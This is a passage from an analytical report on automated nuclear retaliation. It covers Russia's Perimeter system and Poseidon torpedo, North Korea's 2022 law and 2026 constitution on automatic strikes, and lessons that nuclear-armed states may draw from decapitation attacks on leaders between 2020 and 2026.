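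The claim that Perimeter is stabilising is therefore plausible but untested. No public account describes a Soviet or Russian leader switching it on in a real crisis and then deciding to wait. The best-known Soviet false alarm, in September 1983, happened more than a year before the system entered service. Switching it on also creates a danger, because the system could falsely indicate an attack, which RAND lists among the ways a nuclear war could start by accident.

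### Perimeter under Putin

Russian officers have since confirmed that Perimeter exists, but their statements leave unclear how it works. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, told the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda that the system was operational. In November 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general who had led the missile force's main staff in the 1990s, said that it had been modernised, according to a translation in Russian Defense Policy's *“Dead Hand” Alive and Modernized?*. That could mean anything from new rockets and radios to a change in which tasks are automated and which are left to officers.

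Yesin also worried that Perimeter might lose its value if the United States put intermediate-range missiles back in Europe, presumably because too few Russian missiles would survive to receive its order. He said Russia would then have to replace its doctrine of retaliation with one of pre-emptive strikes. He was speaking as a former officer, not announcing policy.

President Vladimir Putin told officials in November 2020 to keep upgrading nuclear command and control systems "no matter how modern and advanced they may be ...", according to The Moscow Times (2020). The newspaper also cited reports that Perimeter would launch missiles automatically. The press often describes Perimeter this way, but the description repeats one side of the old dispute and is not new evidence.

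As far as is known, ordinary Russian practice involves many people. The Nautilus Institute's *Russia’s NC3 and Early Warning Systems* describes a dedicated centre that manages the use of nuclear weapons when the country's highest leaders decide to use them. Russian Life (2025), summarising an investigation by the Russian outlet Dossier Center, reports that officers carrying the nuclear briefcases accompany the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff at all times. When Putin put the nuclear forces on special alert three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, command centres reinforced their duty shifts. There is no public sign that anyone switched on Perimeter. Former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the "Dead Hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, but disclosed nothing about it.

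### Poseidon's purpose and progress

Poseidon became public in November 2015, when Russian state television showed a page of plans for it during a report on a meeting with Putin. Putin officially presented it in March 2018, along with several other new weapons, as an answer to American missile defence. The United States had withdrawn in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defences, and Russian leaders said they feared that interceptors might one day stop whatever part of their arsenal survived a first strike. Poseidon avoids these interceptors by travelling underwater. Putin said it could attack aircraft carriers, coastal fortifications and infrastructure.

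A small nuclear reactor powers Poseidon and gives it an intercontinental range, whereas an ordinary torpedo runs out of energy after some tens of kilometres. Press estimates of Poseidon's warhead yield range from about 2 to 100 megatons, and Russia has not confirmed a figure.

On 29 October 2025 Putin announced that Russia had successfully tested Poseidon the day before. He said that a submarine had launched it with a booster engine, and that its reactor had then started and powered it for a certain time. He did not say how far it had travelled. The submarine Belgorod, which the Russian navy received in 2022, can carry the weapon. A second carrier, the Khabarovsk, left its construction hall at Severodvinsk on 1 November 2025 but still had to undergo sea trials. By the end of 2025 Russia had not announced that Poseidon had entered service.

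### Out of contact for days

Poseidon's autonomy begins after launch. A crew receives an order and releases the vehicle, which must then navigate across an ocean on its own, avoid obstacles and perhaps evade pursuers. Nothing Russia has disclosed suggests that Poseidon would start a nuclear attack without an order.

A ballistic missile also flies itself after launch, and nobody can call it back, but it covers 10,000 kilometres in about half an hour. Poseidon would take about four days to travel that far at 100 kilometres an hour, and more than eight at half that speed. In that time, the two sides could agree to a ceasefire, or the government that ordered the attack could learn that it had made a mistake. A way to recall the weapon would therefore be much more useful for Poseidon than for a missile.

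Recall would be difficult, though. Ordinary radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and the very-low-frequency signals that submarines use reach only tens of metres down. Extremely low frequencies go deeper, and Russia has a transmitter for them near Murmansk, but they take several minutes to carry a few characters. That might be enough for a prearranged stop code, but the transmitter is a huge fixed antenna and would probably be one of the first things an enemy destroyed. The vehicle could also come up at intervals to listen, but this would increase the risk of detection.

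The designers therefore have to choose what Poseidon does when it receives no signal. If it continues, a lost signal could lead to an attack that Russia's government no longer wants. If it stops or disables itself, an enemy could defeat it by destroying the transmitter or jamming the signal. This is the always/never dilemma again, in a weapon that may be out of contact for most of its journey. Russia has not said which rule Poseidon follows, or whether it can receive a stop code.

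Long patrols, which Horowitz and colleagues saw as an attraction of uncrewed submarines, would raise a harder problem. If Russia sent Poseidons to wait off a foreign coast during a crisis, it would be releasing them before deciding to attack. It would then have to send them the order later, or give them a rule for attacking without one. If the rule was to attack after hearing nothing from Russia for long enough, Poseidon would become a dead-hand system with no officer making the final decision. Even without such a rule, Russia could lose a reactor and a warhead in a collision or a breakdown, or another country could recover them. An enemy that detected a Poseidon might also be unable to tell whether it was patrolling or heading for a target.

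Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, raises some of the same questions as Poseidon. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the General Staff reported a test flight of about 15 hours and 14,000 kilometres. Radio contact is easier with a missile in the air than with a torpedo deep underwater, so Burevestnik could in principle receive a recall order, but Russia has not said that it can.

### How well do the two systems fit the insecurity argument?

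Perimeter is better evidence than Poseidon for the view that insecure states accept riskier automation. Soviet officers testified that they feared an American first strike, and Perimeter addresses the fear of decapitation in particular. But the project began years before the weapons that supposedly provoked it, and it had an American predecessor, so the Soviet Union may also have wanted to match the United States. If Surikov and Yarynich are right, the Soviet government limited the automation by keeping officers in the bunker, even though it feared decapitation and had engineers ready to build a fully automatic trigger. If Korobushin is right, insecurity led it to build a system that could launch automatically, but only after a leader had switched it on.

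Russia's decision to keep Perimeter is harder to interpret. Danilevich thought better early warning and faster missiles had made an automatic trigger unnecessary, yet Russia has maintained the wider system for four decades. Its leaders may still fear a decapitation strike, or they may see little reason to scrap a working backup.

Poseidon fits the argument less well. Putin justifies it by saying that Russian retaliation might otherwise not get through, which is a kind of insecurity. But the United States has only 44 interceptors designed to stop intercontinental missiles, and Russia has well over a thousand deployed strategic warheads, so Poseidon is at most insurance against much larger defences in the future. Prestige and bargaining power may explain it equally well. Poseidon also doesn't help leaders who fear decapitation, because its carrier submarine still needs an order. It would be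 stronger evidence about automated launch if Russia sent it on armed patrols with instructions to attack when contact failed, but Moscow has announced no such plan.

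## What does North Korea's doctrine of automatic retaliation commit it to?

North Korea has announced automatic retaliation in a published law but has never shown outsiders a system that could carry it out, whereas the Soviet Union built such a system, Perimeter, without announcing it. Most of what outsiders know about North Korea's doctrine comes from three texts: an April 2013 law, the September 2022 law that replaced it, and the constitution that parliament revised in March 2026.

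### From the 2013 law to the 2026 constitution

North Korea's 2013 law listed the purposes of its nuclear weapons, which included "deterring and repelling the aggression and attack of the enemy" and retaliating against enemy strongholds (Mansourov 2014, *Kim Jong Un's Nuclear Doctrine and Strategy*). According to APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, a commentary by the South Korean defence researcher Lee Sangkyu, the final decision on nuclear use belonged to Kim Jong Un as supreme commander of the army. The law had no rule for what should happen if Kim was dead or out of contact.

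The 2022 law filled that gap. The first part of Article 3 puts the nuclear forces under Kim's sole command, this time as head of the State Affairs Commission, the highest state body. The second creates a command organisation, whose members Kim appoints, to help him make decisions and carry them out. The third covers attacks on the command system. *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), published by 38North, a website that specialises in North Korea, quotes the official English version. If the system is "placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", then "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately", following an "operation plan decided in advance". Davenport notes in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law* (2022) that North Korea had not declared this before.

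The same law lists five situations in which North Korea might use nuclear weapons first. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* summarises one of them as an actual or imminent strike, nuclear or non-nuclear, on the leadership or the nuclear command body. This provision permits Kim to respond to such a strike with nuclear weapons, or to use them before it happens. Article 3, which also covers an attack on the leadership, requires a nuclear strike whether or not he is there to order it.

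Article 89 of North Korea's revised constitution gives command of its nuclear forces to the chairman of the State Affairs Commission. The chairman "may also delegate authority" over their use to a state command body, according to the translation accompanying the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). 38 North's *Quick Take* calls this body the Nuclear Forces Command, and it appears to be the one that the 2022 law created. South Korea's Unification Ministry released the revised constitution in early May 2026, and North Korea posted its own text in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, reports that the North Korean text confirmed the changes already known from the South Korean version.

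The word "may" matters because it leaves the choice to Kim. The Institute's discussion says at one point that the chairman "should" delegate, which would make delegation a duty, but its side-by-side translation has "may". So do 38 North and Sputnik's *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state news agency on the text that North Korea posted.

| Text | Who can order nuclear use | If an attack endangers the command system |
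|---|---|---|
| 2013 law | Kim, as supreme commander | No rule |
| 2022 law, Article 3 | Kim, as head of the State Affairs Commission | A strike follows "automatically and immediately" |
| 2026 constitution, Article 89 | Kim, or the Nuclear Forces Command if he delegates | No rule |

Lee thought the 2022 change of title meant political factors would now count alongside military ones. The 38 North analysis suggested it might reflect strained relations between Kim and the army. The change may mean less than either suggested, since Kim holds both posts and Article 89 names the two posts together.

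### The automatic clause is not in the constitution

North Korea's commitment to automatic retaliation is in Article 3 of its nuclear policy law and dates from September 2022, but many news reports in May 2026 wrongly attributed it to a constitutional change. The News International's *North Korea ‘will fire nuclear weapon’ if Kim is killed* (2026) reported that North Korea had changed its constitution to require a retaliatory strike if a foreign enemy assassinated Kim. International Business Times UK's *North Korea Vows Immediate Nuclear Strike On Assassination Of Kim Jong Un* described a constitutional "Dead Hand". Both articles cite "Article 3 of the nuclear policy law" as evidence, and the text they quote matches the 2022 wording apart from small differences in translation. Article 3 of the constitution is about citizenship, as shown in Pyongyang Examiner's translation, *Constitution of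 the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*.

The mistake probably arose because South Korean intelligence officials discussed the constitution and the law in the same briefing. The headline of Bulin's article, *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*, is misleading in the same way, but the text correctly separates the constitution from the law.

The error makes the doctrine look like a reaction to the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, in February 2026, but the automatic clause is more than three years older. The killing could have influenced Article 89, which parliament adopted the following month, though analysts disagree about whether the article changed anything in practice. The Institute for the Study of War says it is North Korea's first mention of delegation in connection with nuclear command. 38 North thinks the article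 very probably makes public a wartime arrangement that had existed for years, and cites the 2022 law as evidence.

The 2022 law is weak evidence for this, because it requires the command organisation to assist Kim, not to replace him. 38 North's own 2022 analysis found nothing in the law to suggest that Kim meant to pass launch authority to a successor. The Institute is therefore right that the wording is new. 38 North may still be right about the practice, since a government that fears decapitation would probably have a private plan before it published one, though nobody outside North Korea has produced that plan.

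It is also unclear how the two provisions interact. If Kim delegates his authority and then dies, the Nuclear Forces Command could presumably decide not to fire, but Article 3 of the law requires a strike. If he dies without delegating, Article 89 gives no one authority, so only the automatic clause applies.

The doctrine does not bind Kim himself. Davenport expects the law to restrain Pyongyang very little if circumstances change, because the legislature that passed it is largely symbolic. The revised constitution also lets Kim veto laws. The automatic retaliation clause matters more for the officers who would have to apply it after Kim's death, when there might be nobody with clear authority to cancel it.

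### What "automatically" could mean

The clause does not identify who or what would launch the strike. It could describe a standing order to officers, a rule that units fire when they lose contact with headquarters, or a machine.

38 North's 2022 analysis, which drew on a study of five ways Kim could pass on launch authority, including a line of succession and pre-delegation to the military, judged the new law closest to a standing order. Kim would record or program the order in advance and give it to commanders when he feared that an attack might remove him. It would direct them to fire whatever weapons were available from set sites at set targets. The strike would be automatic only in the sense that nobody would make a fresh decision. People would still transmit the order, check it and fire the missiles, and they would need no technology beyond a working radio.

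Such an order would avoid two problems with naming a successor. The successor could become a rival while Kim was alive, and after his death might choose not to retaliate in order to save themselves. The reference to a plan "decided in advance" fits a standing order well. The authors also cite the command organisation's role as a sign that humans stay in the loop, but this is weaker evidence because its members help Kim make and carry out decisions, so an attack that killed him could easily kill them too.

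The second possibility is that launch units fire if they lose contact. The main support for this reading is that the clause refers to the command system and does not mention Kim's death. This would be a form of pre-delegation, with officers at each site judging whether the condition holds. Neither 38 North nor Lee found pre-delegation in the law, and Lee called that reading excessive. Article 89 now allows delegation, but to a central body instead of to crews in the field, which fits better with a decision by a designated official. Bulin reads the article as letting the head of the nuclear command, whom Kim appoints, decide on retaliation. In that case, "automatically" would be an exaggeration.

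Lee thinks the clause probably describes an automated system like Perimeter, and that North Korea will try to build one in the long term if its technology allows. He says Perimeter launches its command rocket automatically, but this is disputed. It seems more likely that officers in a bunker decide whether to launch it, in which case a North Korean copy would be semi-automatic. There is also no public evidence that North Korea has built command rockets or a network of sensors to trigger them.

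A North Korean system would also have more difficulty detecting an attack than the Soviet system, Perimeter. Perimeter's sensors detect nuclear explosions, but South Korea has no nuclear weapons and plans to attack the North's leaders with conventional missiles. A bunker-busting missile produces no radiation and only a small tremor, so a machine would have to infer an attack mostly from the failure of communication links, which can fail for many other reasons.

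Automatic retaliation therefore seems most likely to mean a standing order or a designated official. Both need only people and radios that North Korea already has, and the published texts give some support to each.

### The weapons and the orders that must reach them

North Korea's arsenal has grown a great deal since the first of these laws. Mansourov estimated in 2014 that the country had enough plutonium for four to eight warheads. Han (2026) estimates in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine* that it had about 60 to 100 weapons in July 2026 and could make material for another 7 to 18 each year. United24 Media cites South Korean estimates of about 60 warheads and 2,000 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. These figures depend on outsiders' guesses about hidden enrichment plants and the amount of material in each bomb.

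North Korea's missiles have also become harder to destroy. Liquid-fuelled missiles often need fuelling shortly before launch, which gives an enemy time to find them, whereas a solid-fuelled missile on a truck can leave its shelter and fire much sooner. *North Korea Seeks Nuclear Recognition for U.S. Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that North Korea has tested a solid-fuelled intercontinental missile and has probably deployed tactical nuclear weapons, meant for use on or near the battlefield. Its sea-based strategic weapons are probably not yet in service. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that the country tested more missiles in October 2026, including an intermediate-range one connected to its hypersonic programme.

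Spreading these weapons out protects them but makes them harder to command. The Institute for the Study of War points out that launchers hiding in remote areas may lose contact with headquarters and take no part in a retaliation. In the earlier formula, mobility raises the chance that weapons survive but may lower the chance that an order reaches them. To use invented numbers, if mobility doubled the chance of survival from 30% to 60% but halved the chance of an order arriving from 50% to 25%, the chance of retaliation would stay at 15%. A state that has just bought mobile missiles might therefore look for a way to fire them without a live order from the capital.

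North Korea has announced one system for handling such orders, a computerised nuclear weapons management system called Haekbangasoe, or "nuclear trigger". State media described it in March 2023 and reported that a drill that month had proved it reliable. In April 2024 rocket artillery units practised switching to a nuclear counterattack under this system after the state issued its highest nuclear alert. Despite its name, the system seems to transmit and manage orders, which is level 3 on the scale of automation. North Korea has not disclosed whether the system can do anything if no order comes.

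At the party congress of February 2026, North Korea announced that it would activate and test an integrated nuclear crisis response system. This may be an existing system, an extension of one or something new. Davenport also reports plans for more drills to build confidence in the arsenal's operation. Han describes earlier exercises as realistic simulated strikes on airbases, ports and command centres in South Korea, and infers that North Korea has become proficient at authenticating orders and handling warheads in wartime. Han may be right, but a drill that begins with an order from Kim does not show what the units would do if no order arrived.

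Early warning is the weakest part of the system. Lee calls it weak without giving details, and North Korea is not known to have any satellites that detect missile launches. Pyongyang is also only about 200 kilometres from Seoul, so a ballistic missile from the South could arrive within a few minutes. Launch on warning would therefore be very difficult, which gives North Korea a reason to prepare its retaliation in advance. But whoever has to decide whether an attack has begun will have poor information.

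### Military AI

Kim has taken an interest in military AI. In 2025 state media showed him watching tests of attack drones that they said used AI, and at the 2026 party congress he called for AI and space technology to serve national defence, according to the Institute for the Study of War. The new constitution also requires the state to develop defence science and technology. None of this links AI to nuclear command, and no public evidence shows that North Korea uses machine learning to detect attacks, assess them or issue launch orders.

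That silence is weak evidence in such a secretive country, but the doctrine does not depend on AI. A recorded message and a set of codes would be enough for a standing order, and rule-based software could detect a dead communication line. AI might be more useful for early warning, such as sorting radar signals, but it could not make up for radars and satellites that North Korea does not have.

### When is a command system "in danger"?

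The most dangerous words in the clause may be "placed in danger", because they set a low threshold. A non-nuclear attack that endangered the command system would meet it, even if the system survived and Kim was still alive.

A conventional war could meet this condition in its first hours. South Korea's plans include Kill Chain, to strike the North's missile launchers before they fire, and Massive Punishment and Retaliation, which targets the leadership. Even a campaign that avoided targeting Kim would probably hit radars, headquarters and communications early, as air campaigns usually do. If some of those sites also served the nuclear forces, North Korean officers could reasonably conclude that the nuclear command system was in danger.

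Cyber operations are harder to judge. An American or South Korean intruder might enter a command network only to spy on it, but the network's operators could not rule out an attempt to disable it. They might also mistake a software fault for an intrusion. An accidental failure does not meet the legal condition, because the clause requires "an attack by hostile forces". But an officer at a remote launch site who hears nothing from Pyongyang cannot easily tell whether a transmitter has been bombed or has lost power.

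By Yarynich's account, Perimeter requires signs of a nuclear explosion, and it waits if any link to the General Staff still works. North Korea's law calls for an immediate strike and mentions neither safeguard. The country's secret operation plan may well include similar safeguards, but outsiders cannot rely on that.

The danger of the low threshold depends on who applies it. Under a standing order that headquarters transmits, a small group in or near Pyongyang judges whether the system is in danger, and that group may know more than anyone else. If each launch unit judges for itself, there are many more chances for error. Suppose 20 units lose contact during a crisis, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly concluding that an attack has begun. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one unit fires is about 18%. Under a fully automatic system, nobody would make the judgement,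 and the outcome would depend on how the designers had defined danger.

Physical controls could lower these risks. Analysts writing for 38 North think Kim might keep warheads and missiles in separate places under separate chains of command. A unit that lost contact in peacetime would then have no nuclear-armed missile to fire. But in a crisis, when false alarms and communication failures are more likely, Kim could remove this protection by ordering crews to fit the warheads, disperse the launchers and wait for instructions.

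Kim may also not trust the arrangement to work. A 38 North analysis warns that if its survival in wartime is in doubt, it may do little to deter a decapitation strike, and Kim could feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them. The law already permits first use if an attack on the leadership is imminent, which is one of its five conditions. Because North Korea has poor early warning, Kim might have to judge whether an attack was imminent from troop movements, intercepted messages or an exercise that looked like preparation for war.

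North Korea may have left the wording vague on purpose, to make its enemies hesitate before striking anything near the leadership. That works only if they know what to avoid. To fight a limited war without triggering the automatic clause, a South Korean or American planner would need to know which bunkers, cables and antennas belong to the nuclear command system, and North Korea keeps that secret to protect the system.

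## What have attacks on leaders since 2020 taught nuclear-armed governments?

Since 2020 the United States and Israel have killed or seized two national leaders, the head of a powerful militia and much of Iran's military command. Dead-hand systems are designed for this kind of attack. India and Ukraine have also struck bases close to the nuclear command or forces of Pakistan and Russia.

| Target | Date | How the attackers struck | Who took over |
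|---|---|---|---|
| Qassem Soleimani, head of Iran's foreign operations force | 3 January 2020 | A US drone fired missiles at his car in Baghdad | His deputy, the same day |
| Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Lebanese militia Hezbollah | 27 September 2024 | Israeli jets bombed an underground headquarters in Beirut | His deputy, after about a month |
| Iran's top military commanders | 13 June 2025 | Israeli air strikes | Other senior officers, mostly within a day |
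| Nicolás Maduro, president of Venezuela | 3 January 2026 | US special forces landed by helicopter | The vice-president, within a day or so |
| Ali Khamenei, supreme leader of Iran | 28 February 2026 | Israeli jets fired long-range missiles | His son Mojtaba, after just over a week |

### How the attackers reached them

The United States reportedly learned of Soleimani's flight to Baghdad from informants at Damascus airport. He seems to have had no specific warning. Iran's command structure hardly changed after he was killed, but its forces expected another attack. Five days after his death, and hours after Iran had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran said the operator mistook the plane for a cruise missile and could not reach a commander for permission to fire.

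Nasrallah had more warning. Ten days before his death, Israel blew up thousands of pagers that it had sabotaged before Hezbollah bought them, but he still met other commanders in the Beirut bunker. Israel killed his likely successor about a week later. Hezbollah's units kept firing, though the group accepted a ceasefire in November.

In June 2025 Israel planned to hit 20 to 25 people in its first strike on Iran, because it expected any survivors to be more careful afterwards, according to Deccan Herald's *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*. The commanders did not carry phones, but Israel tracked those of their bodyguards and drivers. The general in charge of protecting senior officials had warned several of the victims at least a month earlier. Iran International reports that some commanders died in a bunker, where a fake message had apparently called them to an urgent meeting.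 On the fourth day Israel dropped six bombs on another bunker, about 30 metres down, where the president and other leaders were meeting, but nobody inside died.

Khamenei was still alive then and replaced most of the dead commanders within a day. Iran launched drones after about six hours and ballistic missiles after about 18. Rezaei, Reddy and colleagues (2025), writing the same day, judged the disruption to command "temporary and limited". They noted that Iran had planned to attack immediately with hundreds of missiles but fired fewer than 100, perhaps because Israel had also hit its launchers. The disruption lasted longer than they expected. Israel killed one of the new commanders within five days, and Iran International found key posts still empty more than 40 days after the war.

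The United States spent months preparing to capture Maduro. Axios' *How the operation to take out Venezuela's Maduro unfolded* (2026) reports that a small CIA team began tracking his habits in August 2025, and that special forces practised on a replica of his house. Dawn's *Mock house, CIA source and Special Forces* reports that the CIA also had a source close to Maduro who could pinpoint him during the raid. Maduro knew he was in danger, because US warships had gathered offshore and Trump had told him a week earlier to surrender. The raid still caught his forces unprepared. US troops reached the compound little more than two hours after Trump's order and were back over the sea with Maduro two and a half hours later.

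CSIS's *Imagery from Venezuela Shows a Surgical Strike, Not Shock and Awe* says Venezuela responded slowly partly because electronic warfare, and possibly cyberattacks, had badly degraded command. The United States did not attack the regular forces' headquarters. Daily Sabah's *Venezuelan army backs Maduro’s VP, Rodríguez, as acting president* reported that the armed forces recognised the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, as acting leader the next day.

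Eight weeks later Israel killed Khamenei. The CIA had tracked him for months and learned that he would meet top officials at his Tehran compound that Saturday morning, according to *'Thought they'd never be caught'* (Williams, 2026). Israel had hacked road cameras around the compound years before. It also had a classified AI platform that searched intercepted data for clues to leaders' movements (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Israel targets Iran’s leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform*, 2026). Israeli jets flew for about two hours and hit the site with air-launched ballistic missiles and 30 precision munitions, WHMI reports. General Dan Caine said US cyberattacks had meanwhile weakened Iran's ability to "see, communicate and respond" (The News International).

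Khamenei also had general warning of an attack. Talks had broken off, and the United States had finished its largest military build-up in the region in two decades. He and his advisers still met above ground, although there were bunkers beneath the compound. The strike wounded his son Mojtaba, who has not appeared in public since. Mojtaba has approved decisions in writing, including a memorandum with the United States in June, according to Axios (2026).

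### Attacks close to nuclear forces

On 10 May 2025, hours before a ceasefire ended their four-day conflict, India struck several Pakistani air bases. One was in Rawalpindi, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Another was at Sargodha, near hills where outside analysts suspect Pakistan stores nuclear weapons, though India denied hitting the hills. After three days of fighting, Pakistan expected more attacks, but it had less than a minute to work out what the missile heading for Rawalpindi was carrying. Nothing suggests that Pakistan's commanders lost contact with their nuclear forces.

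Three weeks later, on 1 June, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones. Its agents had smuggled them into Russia in lorries and released them near the runways, so Russia's early warning radars had nothing to detect. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft. American officials reportedly thought the number was nearer 20, of which about half were destroyed. Several of the bombers were types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia's published doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons in response to attacks that would disrupt its nuclear retaliation, but Russia replied with conventional strikes. The attack had not damaged its submarines, land-based missiles or command system.

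Neither attack was a decapitation strike. The Russian losses are a reason to shelter aircraft and spread them out, but a dead-hand system would not have saved any of the bombers. The Indian strike is more worrying for a government that fears decapitation, because a missile aimed at an airfield could look the same on radar as one aimed at the command centre nearby.

### Leaders can be found, but it takes months

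The simplest lesson is that retaliation should not depend on one person's survival. In most of these cases, the leaders knew for weeks or months that an attack was likely but did not know the date. More attacks may follow. *Targeting Iran's leaders will create a more dangerous regime* (DePetris, 2026) cites an NBC report that US military officials have proposed a new round of strikes on senior Iranian leaders.

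This lesson supports the case for a dead-hand system less than it first appears. Someone has to switch on a system like Perimeter before an attack, and a leader who is still holding meetings above ground may not think it is time to do so. A system that is always on would avoid this problem but would be exposed to every peacetime fault and false alarm.

North Korea may also be a harder target than Iran. Bruce Bennett, a defence analyst who specialises in North Korea, thinks intelligence on its leaders will almost certainly never be as good as it was on Iran's (Bennett, 2026, in *What the Iran War Proved About America's Nuclear Weapons Threat*). Much of what Israel exploited in Tehran was ordinary urban technology, such as traffic cameras, payment systems and bodyguards' phones. Iran had also made itself more vulnerable by routing its communications through a few central hubs so that it could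 cut off its citizens.

Human successors are exposed too. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Israel got into Iranian databases listing the crisis headquarters and fallback sites that leaders would use in an attack. This might lead a government to trust its deputies' bunkers less and an automated system more. But that system would need antennas, cables and sensors, whose locations an intruder could find in the same way.

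### Has the bomb protected anyone?

Iran and Venezuela had no nuclear weapons, and no foreign power has killed or captured the leader of a state that has them. The Toda Peace Institute suggests that Kim Jong Un's gamble on nuclear deterrence arguably paid off, because North Korea could hit American targets in the region and possibly the US mainland. MIT Security Studies Program's *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* argues that the 2025 strikes vindicated North Korea's decision to build a weapon rather than stop just short of one, as Iran did.

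These countries differ in more than whether they have nuclear weapons. The Toda Peace Institute also points to Trump's greater restraint in his first term and to South Korea's reluctance to go to war. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, adds that Trump has kept up a personal relationship with Kim, and that no ally is pushing Washington to attack North Korea as Israel pushed it to attack Iran.

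The table also includes only two national leaders, too few to show whether nuclear weapons protect leaders. If an attacker had picked two countries at random from the 193 members of the United Nations, at most nine of which have nuclear weapons, the chance that neither had them would be at least 91%. A fairer comparison would include only adversaries of the United States. If there were ten of these and three had nuclear weapons, the chance would still be 47%. So we would often see this pattern even if nuclear weapons gave leaders no protection. The better reason to believe they do is the old argument that killing a leader whose officers can fire nuclear missiles is extremely dangerous.

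Nuclear weapons provide limited protection. They did not stop India from bombing Pakistani bases or Ukraine from burning Russian bombers. In May 2023, two drones exploded over the Kremlin. Russia accused Ukraine of trying to kill Putin, which Ukraine denied.

The obvious conclusion for a state without nuclear weapons is to get them. Isfahani (2026) argues in the opinion article *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* that Iran is now reconsidering its ban on them. The conclusion is less clear for a state that already has them. If having the weapons is enough to deter attacks on the leader, automating command and launch adds little. But if they deter such attacks only because the enemy expects retaliation even after the leader's death, the state still needs some way to guarantee retaliation.

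### Iran kept fighting without its leader

On the first day of the 2026 war, the United States hit roughly 1,000 targets in Iran and Israel flew 700 fighter sorties. Bennett stresses that Iran's governmental structure survived. He uses this to question the American threat to end Kim's regime after any nuclear attack, and does not compare human command with automated command. Iran's experience is still relevant to that comparison, because its forces kept retaliating under human command after losing their leader.

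The Revolutionary Guards, the elite force that controls most of Iran's missiles, had prepared for this since the 2000s. Each of Iran's 31 provinces has its own Guard headquarters, whose commander can act when cut off from Tehran, according to RFE/RL's *With Top Brass Dead, Iran Deploys Decentralized 'Mosaic' Strategy To Boost Defenses*. L'Orient Today's *Revolutionary Guard takes wartime lead, adopts stricter stance* reports that the Guards had also named successors up to three levels down and delegated authority before the attack. The day after Khamenei's death, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that military units were following general instructions "given to them in advance". Iran had therefore pre-delegated the use of conventional weapons.

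Small Wars Journal's *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (2026) contrasts this with June 2025, when Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on. It suggests that surprise kept Iran from using its dispersed system properly then, while the American build-up before the second war gave it time to prepare. Destroyed launchers could explain the weaker salvos equally well. Even in June 2025, Iran retaliated within a day. A nuclear reply that comes 18 hours late may be enough for deterrence, provided the weapons survive that long.

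Dispersed command also made Iran's forces harder to control. Within two days of Khamenei's death, they had attacked Oman, which had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026) quotes Araghchi as saying, "What happened in Oman was not our choice." On 4 March Turkey, a NATO member, said it had intercepted an Iranian missile near its border. On 20 March Iran fired two missiles towards the US-British base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, despite Khamenei's longstanding 2,000-kilometre range limit. Isfahani attributes that launch to commanders acting for an absent leader. Iran's commanders could still launch after losing their leader, as the "always" half of the always/never dilemma requires, but they did much worse on the "never" half, which requires preventing unauthorised launches. If the warheads had been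 nuclear, one mistake like the attack on Oman would have been a catastrophe.

Iran's survival is also limited evidence about surviving a nuclear attack. Its officers faced conventional bombing over weeks, with time to regroup between strikes. A few nuclear warheads could have killed all three levels of successors at once.

An automated launch system would not obviously have done better. None of these attacks involved a nuclear explosion, so a copy of Perimeter would have done nothing. A system that fired whenever it lost contact with the leadership might have fired in response to the jamming and cyberattacks that accompanied the raids on Caracas and Tehran, even though the aim in Caracas was to seize one man. The designers of such a system would also have to decide what it should do if the leader is captured alive, since his captors could force him to send a cancellation order.

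### Has any government drawn the automation lesson?

The governments concerned have said little about these attacks that touches on automation. When Araghchi described the lesson Iran had learned, he talked about decentralising. He said that Iran had spent two decades studying American defeats in neighbouring countries, and that "bombings in our capital have no impact on our ability to conduct war", The National (2026) reports. North Korea's diplomats have long cited Iraq, Afghanistan and Libya as examples of what happens to countries without nuclear weapons, according to the New Statesman (2026). Those examples are a reason to keep the weapons but have no bearing on who or what should fire them.

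North Korea has come closer than any other government to saying that attacks on leaders justify automating nuclear launch. Its law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system. But of the five attacks in the table, only Soleimani's killing came before that law. The March 2026 constitution, which parliament adopted weeks after Khamenei's death, lets Kim delegate nuclear authority to a command body. If Khamenei's killing influenced that text at all, it pushed North Korea towards relying on people rather than automation.

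Everything else about North Korea's reaction is inferred by outside analysts. Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, told The News International that "Iran was the wake-up call". The Institute for the Study of War attributes the constitution's new wording to South Korea's plans to strike the North's leaders and to the dispersal of the North's own missiles. The Korea Economic Institute's *Tactical and Operational Lessons North Korea Is Learning From the Iran War* (2026) predicts that Kim will invest in buried facilities, scattered launchers and drones, and warns that he may become more willing to use nuclear weapons early.

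National Defense University's *North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* comes closest to predicting automation. It suggests that North Korea may be moving towards some delegation to front-line units that hold short-range weapons and an "automatic-style" command structure for long-range weapons. That structure could still be a standing order to officers rather than a machine.

As far as is known, Russian leaders have not publicly tied Perimeter to any of these attacks. Putin's 2020 instruction to keep upgrading nuclear command systems came ten months after Soleimani's death, but he did not mention the death in his reported remarks. Medvedev was taunting Trump when he made his "Dead Hand" comment. In August 2025, Pakistan, which had the closest call, announced a new army force armed with conventional missiles. That November, it amended its constitution to create a commander for its strategic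 forces.

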